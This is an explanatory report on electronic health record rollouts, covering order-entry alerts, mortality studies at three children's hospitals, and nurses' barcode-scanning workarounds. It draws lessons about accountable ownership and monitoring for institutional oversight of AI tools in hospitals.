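# Lessons from electronic health record rollouts for institutional AI oversight roles

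## Electronic health records, how they spread and who answers for them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software hospitals and medical practices use to keep patient charts, enter orders and document care. In the United States, EHRs replaced paper charts within about fifteen years. A modern EHR holds a patient's history, test results, drug list and notes. Clinicians do much of their work in it, ordering drugs and scans while it shows them reminders, warnings and risk scores. Hospitals now run AI tools inside the same records, which is one reason Batt and Appelbaum (2025), in *Financialization through Health IT, Part I*, looked back over three decades of health software for lessons on regulating AI.

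### The path of an order

Suppose a doctor admits a woman with a blood clot in her leg and decides to start her on warfarin, a blood thinner. In a paper system, the doctor would write the drug on an order sheet and a clerk or nurse would pass it to the pharmacy. Order entry (CPOE in the literature) is the part of an EHR in which clinicians order drugs, tests and treatments. To use it, the doctor opens the patient's chart, types the first letters of the drug and picks it from a list. The software often fills in a dose, route and schedule, which the doctor accepts or changes.

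Before the doctor signs, the EHR checks the order against the rest of the chart. Most hospitals buy the rules for this check from a specialist company, as a "medication knowledge base" that plugs into the EHR. The rules cover allergies, interactions with other drugs, duplicate treatment, dose, age, pregnancy and existing illness. They are one kind of clinical decision support, meaning EHR functions that advise clinicians. If warfarin clashes with an antibiotic the woman already takes, the EHR shows an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it without following its recommendation. An override can be correct. For example, doctors often give warfarin with heparin, another blood thinner, for the first few days, so a doctor who gets a duplicate treatment alert may already know about the overlap.

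Software can also block an order outright. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is given into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid. Some hospitals have therefore removed the spinal route from the ordering menu, so clinicians cannot place that order and have no alert to dismiss (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*).

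Misleading information is harder to spot. A default dose may suit most adults but not the patient being treated. Two drugs with similar names may appear next to each other in the list. The absence of a warning can also mislead. Warfarin can harm a fetus, but the pregnancy alert appears only if the chart records the pregnancy, and Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep that entry accurate. A doctor who sees no warning cannot tell whether the software checked and found nothing, lacked the information, or never ran the check because the hospital had switched it off.

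The signed order then appears in the pharmacist's work queue. The pharmacist reviews the dose, the other drugs and the laboratory results, calls the doctor if something looks wrong, and releases the drug. This is a real second check by a trained person, but the pharmacist usually reads the same chart and may rely on the same rules, so a pregnancy missing from the doctor's screen is missing from the pharmacist's too. Next the drug appears on the nurse's electronic list of doses due. In hospitals with barcode scanning, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the software compares both with the order. The scan catches a wrong tablet or a wrong patient, but a tablet that matches a wrong order still passes.

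How well these systems protect patients depends heavily on how each hospital's staff set them up. Co and colleagues examined one knowledge base, Medi-Span, using an annual test run by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals. Prescribers enter unsafe orders for 10 to 14 invented patients and record the advice they receive. Medi-Span scored 94% with every alert on, as the manufacturer ships it. Hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. On average they caught 96.6% of the allergy problems but only 22% of the drugs unsuitable for older patients, and they missed nearly a fifth of the orders that could have killed someone. The choice of EHR vendor explained about 0.1% of the variation in hospitals' scores. In one group of 16 hospitals with the same EHR and knowledge base, scores on the 2024 test still ranged from 26% to 89%.

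Two of the five authors work for Medi-Span's maker, which has an interest in attributing the shortfall to its customers. But the variation among hospitals with the same products also suggests that the shortfall comes from customers. It is also not clear that hospitals should aim for 94%, since that score comes from a setting that displays every possible alert. Hospitals switch alerts off partly to limit alert fatigue, in which clinicians become less attentive to alerts, including important ones, because most are irrelevant.

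Two other habits recur wherever people work with such systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it, as when a pharmacist assumes a prescription is safe because no warning appeared. A workaround is an informal method staff use when the official procedure obstructs their work. For example, a doctor who cannot find the right dosing schedule in a menu may type it into a comment box, where the dose-checking rules cannot read it.

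### From El Camino to meaningful use

Doctors at El Camino Hospital in Mountain View, California, were entering orders on screens in the early 1970s. *Computers, Systems Theory, and the Making of a Wired Hospital* (Plotnick, 2010) traces their system to the aerospace company Lockheed. In 1966 Lockheed sent 12 engineers to the Mayo Clinic, where they spent nearly two years learning how a hospital works. They designed the system so that doctors and nurses would use the terminals themselves, while other designers left the computer to secretaries and technicians. Lockheed then ran into financial trouble and in 1971 sold the project to Technicon, a maker of laboratory equipment, which installed it at El Camino.

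The hospital's administrator, R. Edwin Hawkins, and a committee of physicians under Ralph Watson led staff through many revisions, but some called the system a nightmare, according to a 1973 trade-press headline. In August 1974 the board voted to keep it and to pay Technicon $67,379 a month, according to a newspaper report, *Hospital OK’s Computerized* (1974). Plotnick tells this as a success story. For the question of who answers for software, whether the system succeeded matters less than the arrangement at El Camino, which had a named administrator, a committee of users, and a board that decided after watching the system at work for three years.

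Universities including Utah, Duke and Harvard built their own systems, and the Department of Veterans Affairs launched the first modules of its own at 20 medical centers in 1978. Most hospitals were slow to adopt electronic records. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Use on Cognitive Load and Burnout*, a review of the research, attributes the slow uptake of the 1990s to poor acceptance by physicians, a lack of incentives, high costs and data-entry errors.

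In February 2009, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of an economic stimulus law. The act offered payments to hospitals and doctors who adopted a certified EHR and could show "meaningful use" of it, which meant recording specified patient data, using decision support, exchanging information with other providers and reporting on quality. The program had three stages of increasing difficulty, and the first set clinicians 15 core objectives, as *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes. From 2015, clinicians who did not take part had their federal reimbursement reduced.

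A physician could earn up to $44,000 over five years through Medicare or $63,750 over six years through Medicaid, MDedge reported. Participating hospitals received $3.3 million each on average. In total, the government paid hospitals $21.8 billion and office-based providers $16.2 billion, according to *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020). Doctors reported their own compliance through a website, with little checking. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated from a sample that $729.4 million, or 12% of the money paid to individual professionals, went to people who had not met the requirements.

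Adoption of electronic health records rose steeply. The figures below come from *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) and *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026), both from ONC, the federal health IT office.

| Year | Hospitals with a "basic" EHR | Hospitals with a certified EHR | Office-based physicians with an EHR |
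|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | – | 17% |
| 2012 | 44% | 91% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 99% | 51% |
| 2018 | 98% | 99% | 82% |
| 2024 | – | over 99% | 91% |

The hospital columns measure different things. A certified EHR is a product that has passed a federal test, while a "basic" EHR is a set of ten functions that a hospital has working in at least one clinical unit. In 2012, nine in ten hospitals had the certified product, but fewer than half had the ten functions. The definition in the physician column changes from basic systems in 2008 to certified ones in 2024.

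The 9% starting point also makes the change look more sudden than it was because, as Everson and colleagues point out, a hospital with nine of the ten functions counted the same as a hospital with none. They went back to the original survey and found that the median hospital already had six. In a separate survey, 73% of hospitals said they had at least partly installed an EHR by 2008. Many of the nearly complete hospitals lacked electronic drug ordering, physicians' notes, or both. So for a good number of them, having doctors order and write in the electronic chart was a bigger change after 2009 than the chart itself. Software begins to shape clinical decisions when doctors start using it this way.

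To test whether the payments caused the rise, the health policy researchers Adler-Milstein and Jha compared hospitals that could receive them with hospitals that could not. Among eligible hospitals, adoption grew by 3.2% a year before the law and 14.2% a year after it. Among ineligible hospitals, it grew by 0.1% a year before and 3.3% a year after, Fierce Healthcare reported in 2017. Subtracting the ineligible hospitals' increase from the eligible hospitals' increase leaves a gain of nearly eight percentage points a year. The comparison is imperfect because the ineligible group consisted largely of specialized hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation facilities, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to anything except the program.

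### Promises and results

Supporters of the law expected EHRs to make care safer and cheaper. Paper records had well-known faults, including illegible handwriting, charts that were unavailable when needed, and poor handovers between staff. President Obama put the savings at about $80 billion a year. For The Record, a trade magazine, noted at the time that two physicians writing in *The Wall Street Journal* had called that figure exaggerated.

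So far, the evidence favors those who doubt that EHRs cut costs. Batt and Appelbaum, who are openly critical of the industry, conclude that EHRs improved billing and communication inside hospitals but did not necessarily save money. Few studies count the full expense of installing and upgrading the systems and retraining staff.

Electronic health records have a mixed safety record. Legible orders and automatic checks stop some errors, and the average Leapfrog score among Medi-Span hospitals rose from 61.1% in 2017 to 68.8% in 2019. Co and colleagues also cite Leung and colleagues, who found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every five-point rise in score. At that rate, a hospital that gained 20 points would remove almost nine-tenths of such injuries. That is too large an effect to come from alerts alone, so hospitals that score well probably do other things well too. The records also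 introduced new errors, such as outdated information being copied and pasted from note to note.

The disappointment is plainest in clinicians' workload. Batt and Appelbaum describe physicians spending more time on data entry, less with patients, and extra hours at home finishing notes. *Almanac Copilot* (Zakka, Cho and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which nearly 75% of clinicians with symptoms of burnout named the EHR as a source. That figure covers only clinicians who already have symptoms and relies on their own explanations, so it does not show how much burnout the software causes.

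### Who answers for hospital software

Suppose the woman starting warfarin was pregnant, no warning appeared, and the drug harmed the fetus. A surprising number of people would have had some part in the missing warning.

The vendors of the EHR and the knowledge base wrote the software and decided which settings a customer may change. The hospital's board approved the purchase. Its executives set the budget, the staffing and the launch date. The IT department installed the system and maintains it. Committees of doctors, pharmacists and nurses chose which alerts to show. In many hospitals, they worked with a chief medical information officer (CMIO), a physician executive responsible for how clinical software supports care. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each handled the order and had a duty to this patient to use their own judgment.

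Regulators were less directly involved. Testing bodies authorized by ONC had certified the EHR before the hospital installed it, but certification does not cover the settings a hospital chooses afterwards. Co and colleagues judge that the certification program's evaluations of installed systems "were never effective". Since 2022, the federal agency that runs Medicare has required each hospital to attest every year that it has done its own review of the SAFER guides, a set of self-assessment recommendations for EHR safety.

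Leaving the vendor is rarely a practical remedy because it is usually too costly or disruptive, a form of dependence called vendor lock-in. Batt and Appelbaum argue that the rush to collect HITECH payments strengthened the established vendors' hold on the market.

With so many parties involved, it helps to distinguish responsibility, authority and accountability, which people often confuse. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, authority is the power to change a tool or turn it off, and accountability is the obligation to answer for its results. The pharmacist is responsible for checking the warfarin order and can refuse to release the drug, but has no authority to switch the pregnancy alert back on. An IT analyst could do that in minutes, but would normally wait for a committee's instruction. The committee has the authority, but it may meet only once a month, and when a dozen members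 share a decision it can be hard to say which of them answers for it. The chief executive is accountable for the whole hospital, but has quite possibly never heard of the alert.

An accountable owner would close that gap. This is a named person who must answer for a tool's results and has the authority to change it or turn it off. Without one, people tend to focus on whoever last handled the order, because that person's name is in the log.

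A hospital can formally make someone responsible for software without putting them in a position to act, so every case of failed or risky software should be examined for who was answerable for the tool's results, what they could see, and what they could stop. They might have seen error reports, counts of overridden alerts and complaints from the wards, or only the vendor's assurance that the system worked. They might have been able to stop a single order, an alert, or the launch itself.

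## One order-entry system at three children's hospitals

In October 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved its doctors from paper orders to order entry software made by Cerner. The whole hospital switched in six days. It wanted the software partly because a 1999 Institute of Medicine report had drawn attention to medical errors, and the Leapfrog Group was promoting order entry as a remedy. The hospital also hoped to be among the first children's hospitals in the country to place every order by computer, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006).

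Doctors there tested whether fewer children died after the system's launch. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied the records of 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialized care. In the 13 months before the launch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjusting for other factors linked to death, Han and colleagues found that the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high after the launch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The unadjusted odds ratio was about 2.4, so the measured differences between the two groups do not explain the rise.

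They suggested that delay was mainly responsible. Before the launch, doctors could write orders for a child who was still on the way, so the drugs were ready on arrival. Afterwards, doctors had to wait until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission.

Ordering also took longer. Joseph Carcillo, one of the main authors, said in an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that a handwritten order took seconds, while an order for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. Order sets, ready-made bundles of orders for common situations, would have helped, but the hospital launched without working ones. After the doctor signed an order, a nurse had to activate it and a pharmacist had to process it. While the pharmacist was using the order, Carcillo said, the doctor could not enter more orders, even if the child was getting worse.

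The hospital also moved all medications to the pharmacy, including urgent drugs that nurses used to take from a dispensing machine at the bedside, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order entry system associated with increased pediatric mortality*. Doctors and nurses spent more time at computers, which sometimes froze, so they had less time to watch the child and talk to each other.

Other staff at the same hospital thought the launch had gone well. *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and colleagues, 2005), published in the same journal a month before Han's paper, described the launch's "early success" and credited a positive working environment. The hospital said it had halved medication errors and was delivering drugs faster, according to Health Imaging's *Cerner to make EHR a reality at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh*.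 These claims may be compatible with the deaths. If most children got their drugs sooner but the few who arrived in crisis got theirs later, the hospital's average delivery time would improve while its sickest patients did worse.

### Seattle's changes

Seattle Children's Hospital went live with the same system in 2003, about two years before Han and colleagues published. Leaders of the two hospitals had already reviewed the Pittsburgh launch together, and Seattle planned its own to avoid the same problems. The hospital built standardized order sets and found other ways to make ordering faster. In an emergency, staff could still get a drug without ordering it through the computer. The hospital also pressed doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

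Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, compared the 13 months before and after the launch in Seattle's 20-bed pediatric intensive care unit, which admitted 2,533 patients in that time. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a drop small enough to be chance. The standardized mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected given how ill the children were, fell from 0.98 to 0.77. Among the 284 children who came from other facilities, the group most like Pittsburgh's, mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which was also not significant. They still found no rise when they counted only the first five months after the launch, as in Pittsburgh.

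Carcillo had said a few months earlier that he did not think this technology could work for patients who need many drugs quickly. Seattle's figures count against that view. They cover only 284 transferred children, too few to rule out a modest increase in deaths, but they make an increase as large as Pittsburgh's look unlikely. Del Beccaro and colleagues considered the lessons from the earlier launch essential to their own.

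### Packard, five years later

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford started its order entry project in January 2006, a month after Han's paper appeared, and went live in November 2007. Its chief medical information officer, Christopher Longhurst, described the preparation in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010). Staff spent 18 months planning and redesigning their work. Before the launch they ran the software in parallel with the paper process, because scripted tests on invented patients would not show how it behaved on a working ward. They introduced 300 order sets. They also sent drug interaction alerts to pharmacists instead of doctors, since wrong doses are the greater danger to children.

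Longhurst and his colleagues then compared deaths across the hospital, excluding obstetric patients, from 2001 to April 2009. Monthly deaths fell from 1.008 to 0.716 per 100 discharges (Frieden, 2010). After adjustment, the fall was 20%, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 40%, so the effect could have been anything from almost zero to very large. They estimated that there were 36 fewer deaths than expected over 18 months.

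The researchers warned against crediting the software alone. Longhurst stressed in Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) that they had found a correlation. Over the same period, the hospital adjusted staffing in intensive care, started a residency program for nurses, and set up rapid response teams, which go to patients who are suddenly deteriorating. Such teams exist to prevent deaths, so mortality could well have fallen somewhat without the new software. Frieden also noted significant differences in patients' age, ethnicity and severity of illness between the two periods.

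The usual argument for order entry, that it saves lives by preventing drug errors, does not fit Packard's result. Longhurst said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that harm from medication, already rare at Packard, did not change significantly. He suspected that speed mattered more, because the time from an urgent drug order to the dose had improved by 20%. If he is right, Packard's gain and Pittsburgh's loss both came from changes in how long children waited for treatment.

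### How alike the three launches were

All three hospitals bought the same core order-entry product from Cerner. Pittsburgh and Seattle used the same system, which Pittsburgh had installed more or less as it came. Packard went live five years after Pittsburgh, and Longhurst said his team there had customized the core product "a tremendous amount", so Packard's doctors were not working with the same screens and order sets as Pittsburgh's.

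The studies also counted different patients over different periods.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Packard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2002 | 2003 | November 2007 |
| Patients counted | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | All inpatients except obstetric |
| Follow-up after launch | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Mortality before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.008 per 100 discharges |
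| Mortality after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.716 per 100 discharges |
| Adjusted result | Odds of death 3.28 times as high | No significant change | 20% lower |

Longhurst concluded from his experience that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". He pointed to a simulation study in which the six best-scoring hospitals had six different vendors. The Leapfrog scores that Co and colleagues later examined also suggest this. These results are decent evidence about how well hospitals catch unsafe orders, but the three mortality studies support his conclusion much less than they first appear to.

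All three studies compare a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) counts order entry as one of five changes in Pittsburgh. The others were the ban on ordering before the patient arrived, the central pharmacy, the separation of nurses from doctors and new staff roles. Moving drugs to a central pharmacy might have slowed treatment even with paper orders. *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls* (Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner, 2006) adds that Han and colleagues never measured the delays they described. The mechanism is plausible, but it rests on what clinicians recalled.

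The season is less of a concern because, as The Hospitalist reported, the link with mortality held when the researchers compared matching five-month periods. Pittsburgh's five months ran from October to March, when children's illnesses differ from those of summer. The short follow-up is a fair objection to any claim about lasting effects. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients in an academic emergency department* argues that five months gave physicians too little time to adapt. But the first months are the ones that matter for judging a launch, and Longhurst said Pittsburgh's whole increase in mortality came in the first three.

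The differences between patients are harder to account for. Before the launches, 2.8% of Pittsburgh's transferred children died, compared with 9.6% of Seattle's. Seattle counted only children in intensive care, while just 57% of Pittsburgh's needed it, according to *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007). In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) collected comments from seven experts and called the two studies "almost non-comparable". Packard is even less comparable. Its pediatric intensive care unit started using the system about ten months after the other units, and its cardiovascular unit had not started when the study ended. The children most like Pittsburgh's were treated without the system for more than half the follow-up, so Packard's fall in deaths is poor evidence about launching order entry in intensive care.

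It also matters who produced the figures. The Seattle paper's lead author was the hospital's CMIO, and the Packard paper's authors included that hospital's CMIO and chief executive. Their figures may still be right, but a hospital has more reason to publish a good launch than a bad one. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) praised the Pittsburgh doctors for their courage and said that setbacks of this kind were "all too common".

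The most telling evidence is probably a problem that Packard and Pittsburgh shared. Packard's staff found that they could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough to order for them by computer, and Pittsburgh had had nearly the same problem with transferred children. Packard left those babies' orders on paper for six months, while Pittsburgh had sent every order through the computer from the start. So the technology mattered, because it created a similar hazard at both hospitals, but each hospital's decisions determined whether the hazard reached a patient. Gesteland and colleagues similarly conclude that the deaths in Pittsburgh may have been impossible to foresee, but that the late drugs should not have been a surprise.

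### Mortality at larger groups of hospitals

In *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system*, Keene and colleagues (2007) tested the Pittsburgh finding among children admitted directly to neonatal and pediatric intensive care at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. Among 1,291 patients, they found no difference in mortality after the system was introduced. They thought that careful preparation, tailoring to each unit, and heavy technical support might be the reason.

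Comparing many hospitals makes it easier to separate the effects of a launch from those of local events. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) compared 17 hospitals that launched an EHR in 2011 or 2012 with 399 others in the same regions. Among Medicare patients, deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% in the 90 days before launch to 7.15% in the 90 days after. That increase just missed statistical significance, and comparison with the other hospitals showed no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety events. NEJM Journal Watch noted that all 17 hospitals had switched over in a single day. A fast switch evidently need not increase deaths, so Pittsburgh's lack of preparation is more likely to blame than its six-day rollout. But most Medicare patients are over 65, and an average across 17 hospitals could easily hide one launch that went badly.

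Mortality results look better over longer periods. In *Electronic health records associated with lower hospital mortality after systems have time to mature*, Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) followed hospitals from 2008 to 2013. The sample included 3,249 hospitals, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation, which funded the research. Each EHR function a hospital had at the start was associated with 30-day mortality 0.11 percentage points higher, and mortality then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions as they matured. At that rate, the initial disadvantage disappears in a little over a year. The software may not have caused that disadvantage, since hospitals with more functions could also have had sicker patients.

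Bogale, Derseh and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings*, reviewed 54 studies and estimated that electronic records lower the odds of death by about 5%. More than half the studies found no significant difference in mortality. Only two found a significant increase, Han's study and a randomized trial of a kidney injury alert rather than a hospital-wide launch. Pittsburgh therefore looks like an exception, at least among the hospitals that published.

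Deaths are a crude measure, however, and other problems are common after a launch. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 studies of hospitals and clinics that replaced one EHR with another, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs has since been doing nationally. Many measures worsened at first and then recovered. At one large academic system, reports of medication safety problems among children rose fivefold and took three months to return to normal. A hospital should expect some problems like these and decide in advance who will handle them.

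### Who can delay a launch and who watches afterwards

In Pittsburgh, the people who first saw the trouble had little power to stop it. Carcillo thought doctors should have another way to get urgent drugs, but he expected the hospital to reply that if they needed one, it should not have the system at all. He doubted that administrators would give up a system they had paid so much for unless an agency forced them to. He said that if he had "the power over it," he would call it not ready. This is one doctor's account, and according to Healthcare Innovation, James Levin and his colleagues at the hospital did eventually trace the causes of the increase and reverse it.

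Packard could delay or avoid the switch for its most fragile patients without canceling the project, because it brought in intensive care ten months late and left some babies' orders on paper. The head of a clinical unit seems the right person to have that power, since they know what a ten-minute delay does to their patients and are not answerable for the project's schedule. Whoever runs the project should not be able to overrule them alone, because a project manager is judged on meeting the launch date. Outside deadlines make it harder to hold a unit back. Longhurst complained in 2010 that federal incentives were pushing hospitals to install order entry "faster, rather than properly".

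Delay also carries risks. When a hospital runs paper and electronic orders side by side, staff have to look in two places for each patient's drugs. And if order entry did cause the whole fall in deaths at Packard, two more patients would have died for every month of waiting. These risks are a good reason to require a unit head who postpones a launch to state what is wrong and what would fix it, but they do not seem a good reason to deny unit heads the power to postpone.

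Monitoring is a separate job, and it needs someone who can act on the results. At Packard that was the board, which received a dashboard of 32 indicators for the project. These indicators included the time from order to result for urgent tests, the number of orders doctors still gave verbally, and mortality, which Longhurst's team added because of what happened at Pittsburgh.

Pittsburgh's numbers suggest how quickly such monitoring could work. About 110 transferred children arrived each month after the launch. At the old death rate, roughly three of them would have died each month, but an average of seven did. Seven deaths in one month could be bad luck, but fourteen in two months, when the hospital expected six, would have been hard to dismiss. Only someone counting transferred children separately would have noticed, since a few extra deaths are easy to miss in a whole hospital's total.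 Similarly, an AI tool's average accuracy can conceal poor results for a small group of patients. Tracking the time from order to dose for the transferred children would have given an earlier warning, probably within days.

Intermountain Healthcare, a system of 23 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, later did this more rigorously. *Looking Behind the Curtain* describes how it introduced a Cerner EHR one region at a time while researchers tracked 41 measures of quality, safety and productivity every month from February 2013 to July 2017, using sites that had not yet switched as a comparison. Miake-Lye and colleagues report that emergency department waits lengthened after launch and recovered within a year, while new patient visits and laboratory orders had not recovered when the study ended. A single hospital has no such comparison group, but it can record its own figures for several months before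 the launch and decide in advance which results would require returning a unit to paper and who would give that order.

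## Nurses' workarounds to barcode scanning

After a launch, staff have to fit new software into ordinary shifts, and they may not use it as the hospital planned. Researchers have studied this closely among nurses who scan barcodes when they give out drugs. They walked beside nurses on their rounds and compared what they saw with the written procedure.

### What each scan checks

Nurses scan barcodes just before giving a drug, the last step between an order and a patient. Nobody checks the drug after that, so a mistake at this step is far more likely to reach the patient than one made earlier.

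*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes how nurses give drugs using barcode scanning. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in, collects the drugs, and compares their labels with the patient's electronic list of doses due. The nurse then scans each package and the patient's wristband, gives the drug, and records the dose. If something does not match the order, the computer beeps or shows an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the scan when a barcode will not read.

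Lichtner and Dowding (2022), in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, break this routine into four checks.

| Check | Error it should catch | How a nurse can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient's name and date of birth, and compare them with the wristband | The patient is wearing someone else's wristband | Assume the wristband is right |
| Scan the wristband to open the record | The nurse opens another patient's record | Pick the patient from a list on the screen |
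| Scan each package before giving the drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | Scan the package after the patient has taken the drug |
| Finish with one patient before starting the next | One patient's drugs go to another | Scan several patients' drugs in one batch |

A dose that matches the order passes the barcode scan even if the order is wrong. This happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), when a nurse scanned the tablets in an antibiotic overdose. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, a nurse who follows every step will give the drug to the wrong person, unless the nurse knows the patient well enough to find the order odd.

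Barcode scanning seems to reduce medication errors, though results vary. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), the published plan for a Dutch study, cites earlier research in which scanning reduced errors by about 30%, from 14.4% of observed doses to 9.9%. *Information technology and medication safety* (van der Veen, 2018) cites a review in which three studies found significantly fewer errors after hospitals introduced scanning and one found significantly more, partly because of workarounds.

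### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel and colleagues studied a 470-bed university hospital in the Midwest and a group of four East Coast hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff and managers, and attended meetings about the scanners. At the Midwestern hospital, they also helped a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers list every way that giving a drug could go wrong. The team found 202 ways, 92 of which involved the scanning system. The researchers also read one month of override records from the East Coast hospitals. By watching nurses, they found workarounds that left no trace in the records. They also found reasons for overrides in the records that an observer could not have seen.

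They found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff skip a step:

- scanning a drug without looking at its name and dose
- giving a drug without reading the special instructions for it
- giving a drug without checking for new orders
- skipping the second nurse's check on a high-risk drug
- not scanning the patient
- not scanning the drug
- in the doctors' case, not reviewing which drugs the patient has actually received

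In one type, staff do things in the wrong order, recording a dose before the patient has swallowed it. In the other seven, they do something the procedure does not allow:

- scanning a copy of the patient's barcode instead of the wristband
- carrying several patients' drugs at once
- scanning a wrapper after taking the drug out of it
- scanning one package several times to stand for several tablets
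- taking the scanner into the room and leaving the screen that shows the alarm in the corridor
- recording a full dose after giving part of one
- muting the alarm

The researchers traced these habits to 31 causes. Twelve were organizational, 11 came from the technology, and the rest came from the task, the patient or the building. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some carts were too big for patients' rooms. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. The scanner beeped for both successful and wrong scans, so nurses could confuse the two.

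In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the scan for 31,772 of 307,698 drugs (10.3%) and for 6,035 of 142,203 patient checks (4.2%). They recorded that the barcode would not scan in about 77% of the drug overrides, and that the drug had no readable barcode in another 16%. In 60% of the patient overrides, they recorded that the wristband was missing or unreadable. These reasons suggest that nurses were mostly coping with bad equipment and labels rather than dismissing warnings. But nurses supplied the reasons themselves, and may sometimes have chosen "would not scan" because it was easy to give.

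The scanners also caught many mistakes. From June 2006 to May 2007, nurses at the same four hospitals apparently switched to a different drug or patient after 23,828 alerts, or about 65 a day.

### How the log can record a check that never happened

Suppose the woman with the blood clot is due her evening warfarin. The medication cart is too wide for her room, so her nurse leaves it in the corridor. He has taped a copy of her wristband barcode to the cart, next to copies for his other patients. Koppel and colleagues found such copies on carts, doorjambs, clipboards and supply closets, and on nurses' belts and sleeves.

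Outside a patient's room, a nurse scans a copy of her wristband barcode, and the computer opens her record. He scans the warfarin, and the computer matches the drug, dose and time to her order. He confirms the dose and carries the tablet into the room. Someone asks him a question on the way in, and he mistakenly gives the tablet to the patient in the next bed.

The log now shows the nurse's badge, the woman's barcode, the correct drug and the correct time, with no alert and no override. But the computer compared the package with a sticker on a cart, and nobody checked who took the tablet. The next day, a blood test may show that the woman's blood is clotting too easily. Her doctor sees a record that she took her warfarin and may raise the dose. If the other patient starts to bleed, that patient's chart will have no record of warfarin.

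Such a scan does not count as an override, so the 4.2% figure leaves it out and the nurse appears careful. A colleague who walks to the bedside, finds a damaged wristband and records an override will have a higher override rate than the nurse who uses the stickers, so a manager who judged them by that rate would favor the wrong nurse.

### How often Dutch nurses worked around the scanner

Koppel and colleagues did not measure how common each workaround was. In the Dutch study, three trained pharmacy students observed 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients at four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew the students were watching them but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the orders and the ward's procedures.

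Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) found in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* that nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of doses. They had assumed 8% when planning the study. The most common type, 36% of workarounds, was a departure from the basic procedure, such as scanning nothing. Another 28% involved scanning the patient, often because the patient had no wristband.

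The number of workarounds counted depends on what each hospital's rules allowed. According to the study's plan, staff at some of the hospitals officially kept short-stay surgical patients' wristbands on the medication cart. At one hospital, if a patient was asleep or away, the procedure was to leave the drug at the bedside, register it as given, and check at 2 a.m. Both practices resemble workarounds on Koppel and colleagues' list, but these Dutch nurses were following the rules, and neither research team counted practices as workarounds if hospital policy allowed them. A hospital's own procedures can therefore make its records unreliable.

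Workload was the strongest predictor of workarounds. Nurses used them for 45% of doses when each nurse had five patients or fewer, and for 85% when each had six or more. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high with the heavier load (95% confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). Workarounds were also more common on the evening round than in the morning. Experienced nurses used them about as often as new ones, and the share of drugs that came with a barcode made no significant difference.

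Differences between hospitals may partly explain the workload result. The average number of patients per nurse ranged from four at one hospital to seven at another, and each hospital had its own software and procedures. With only four hospitals, the effect of workload is hard to separate from the effects of software and procedures. Still, the gap between 45% and 85% is wide, and nurses with less time would plausibly skip time-consuming steps.

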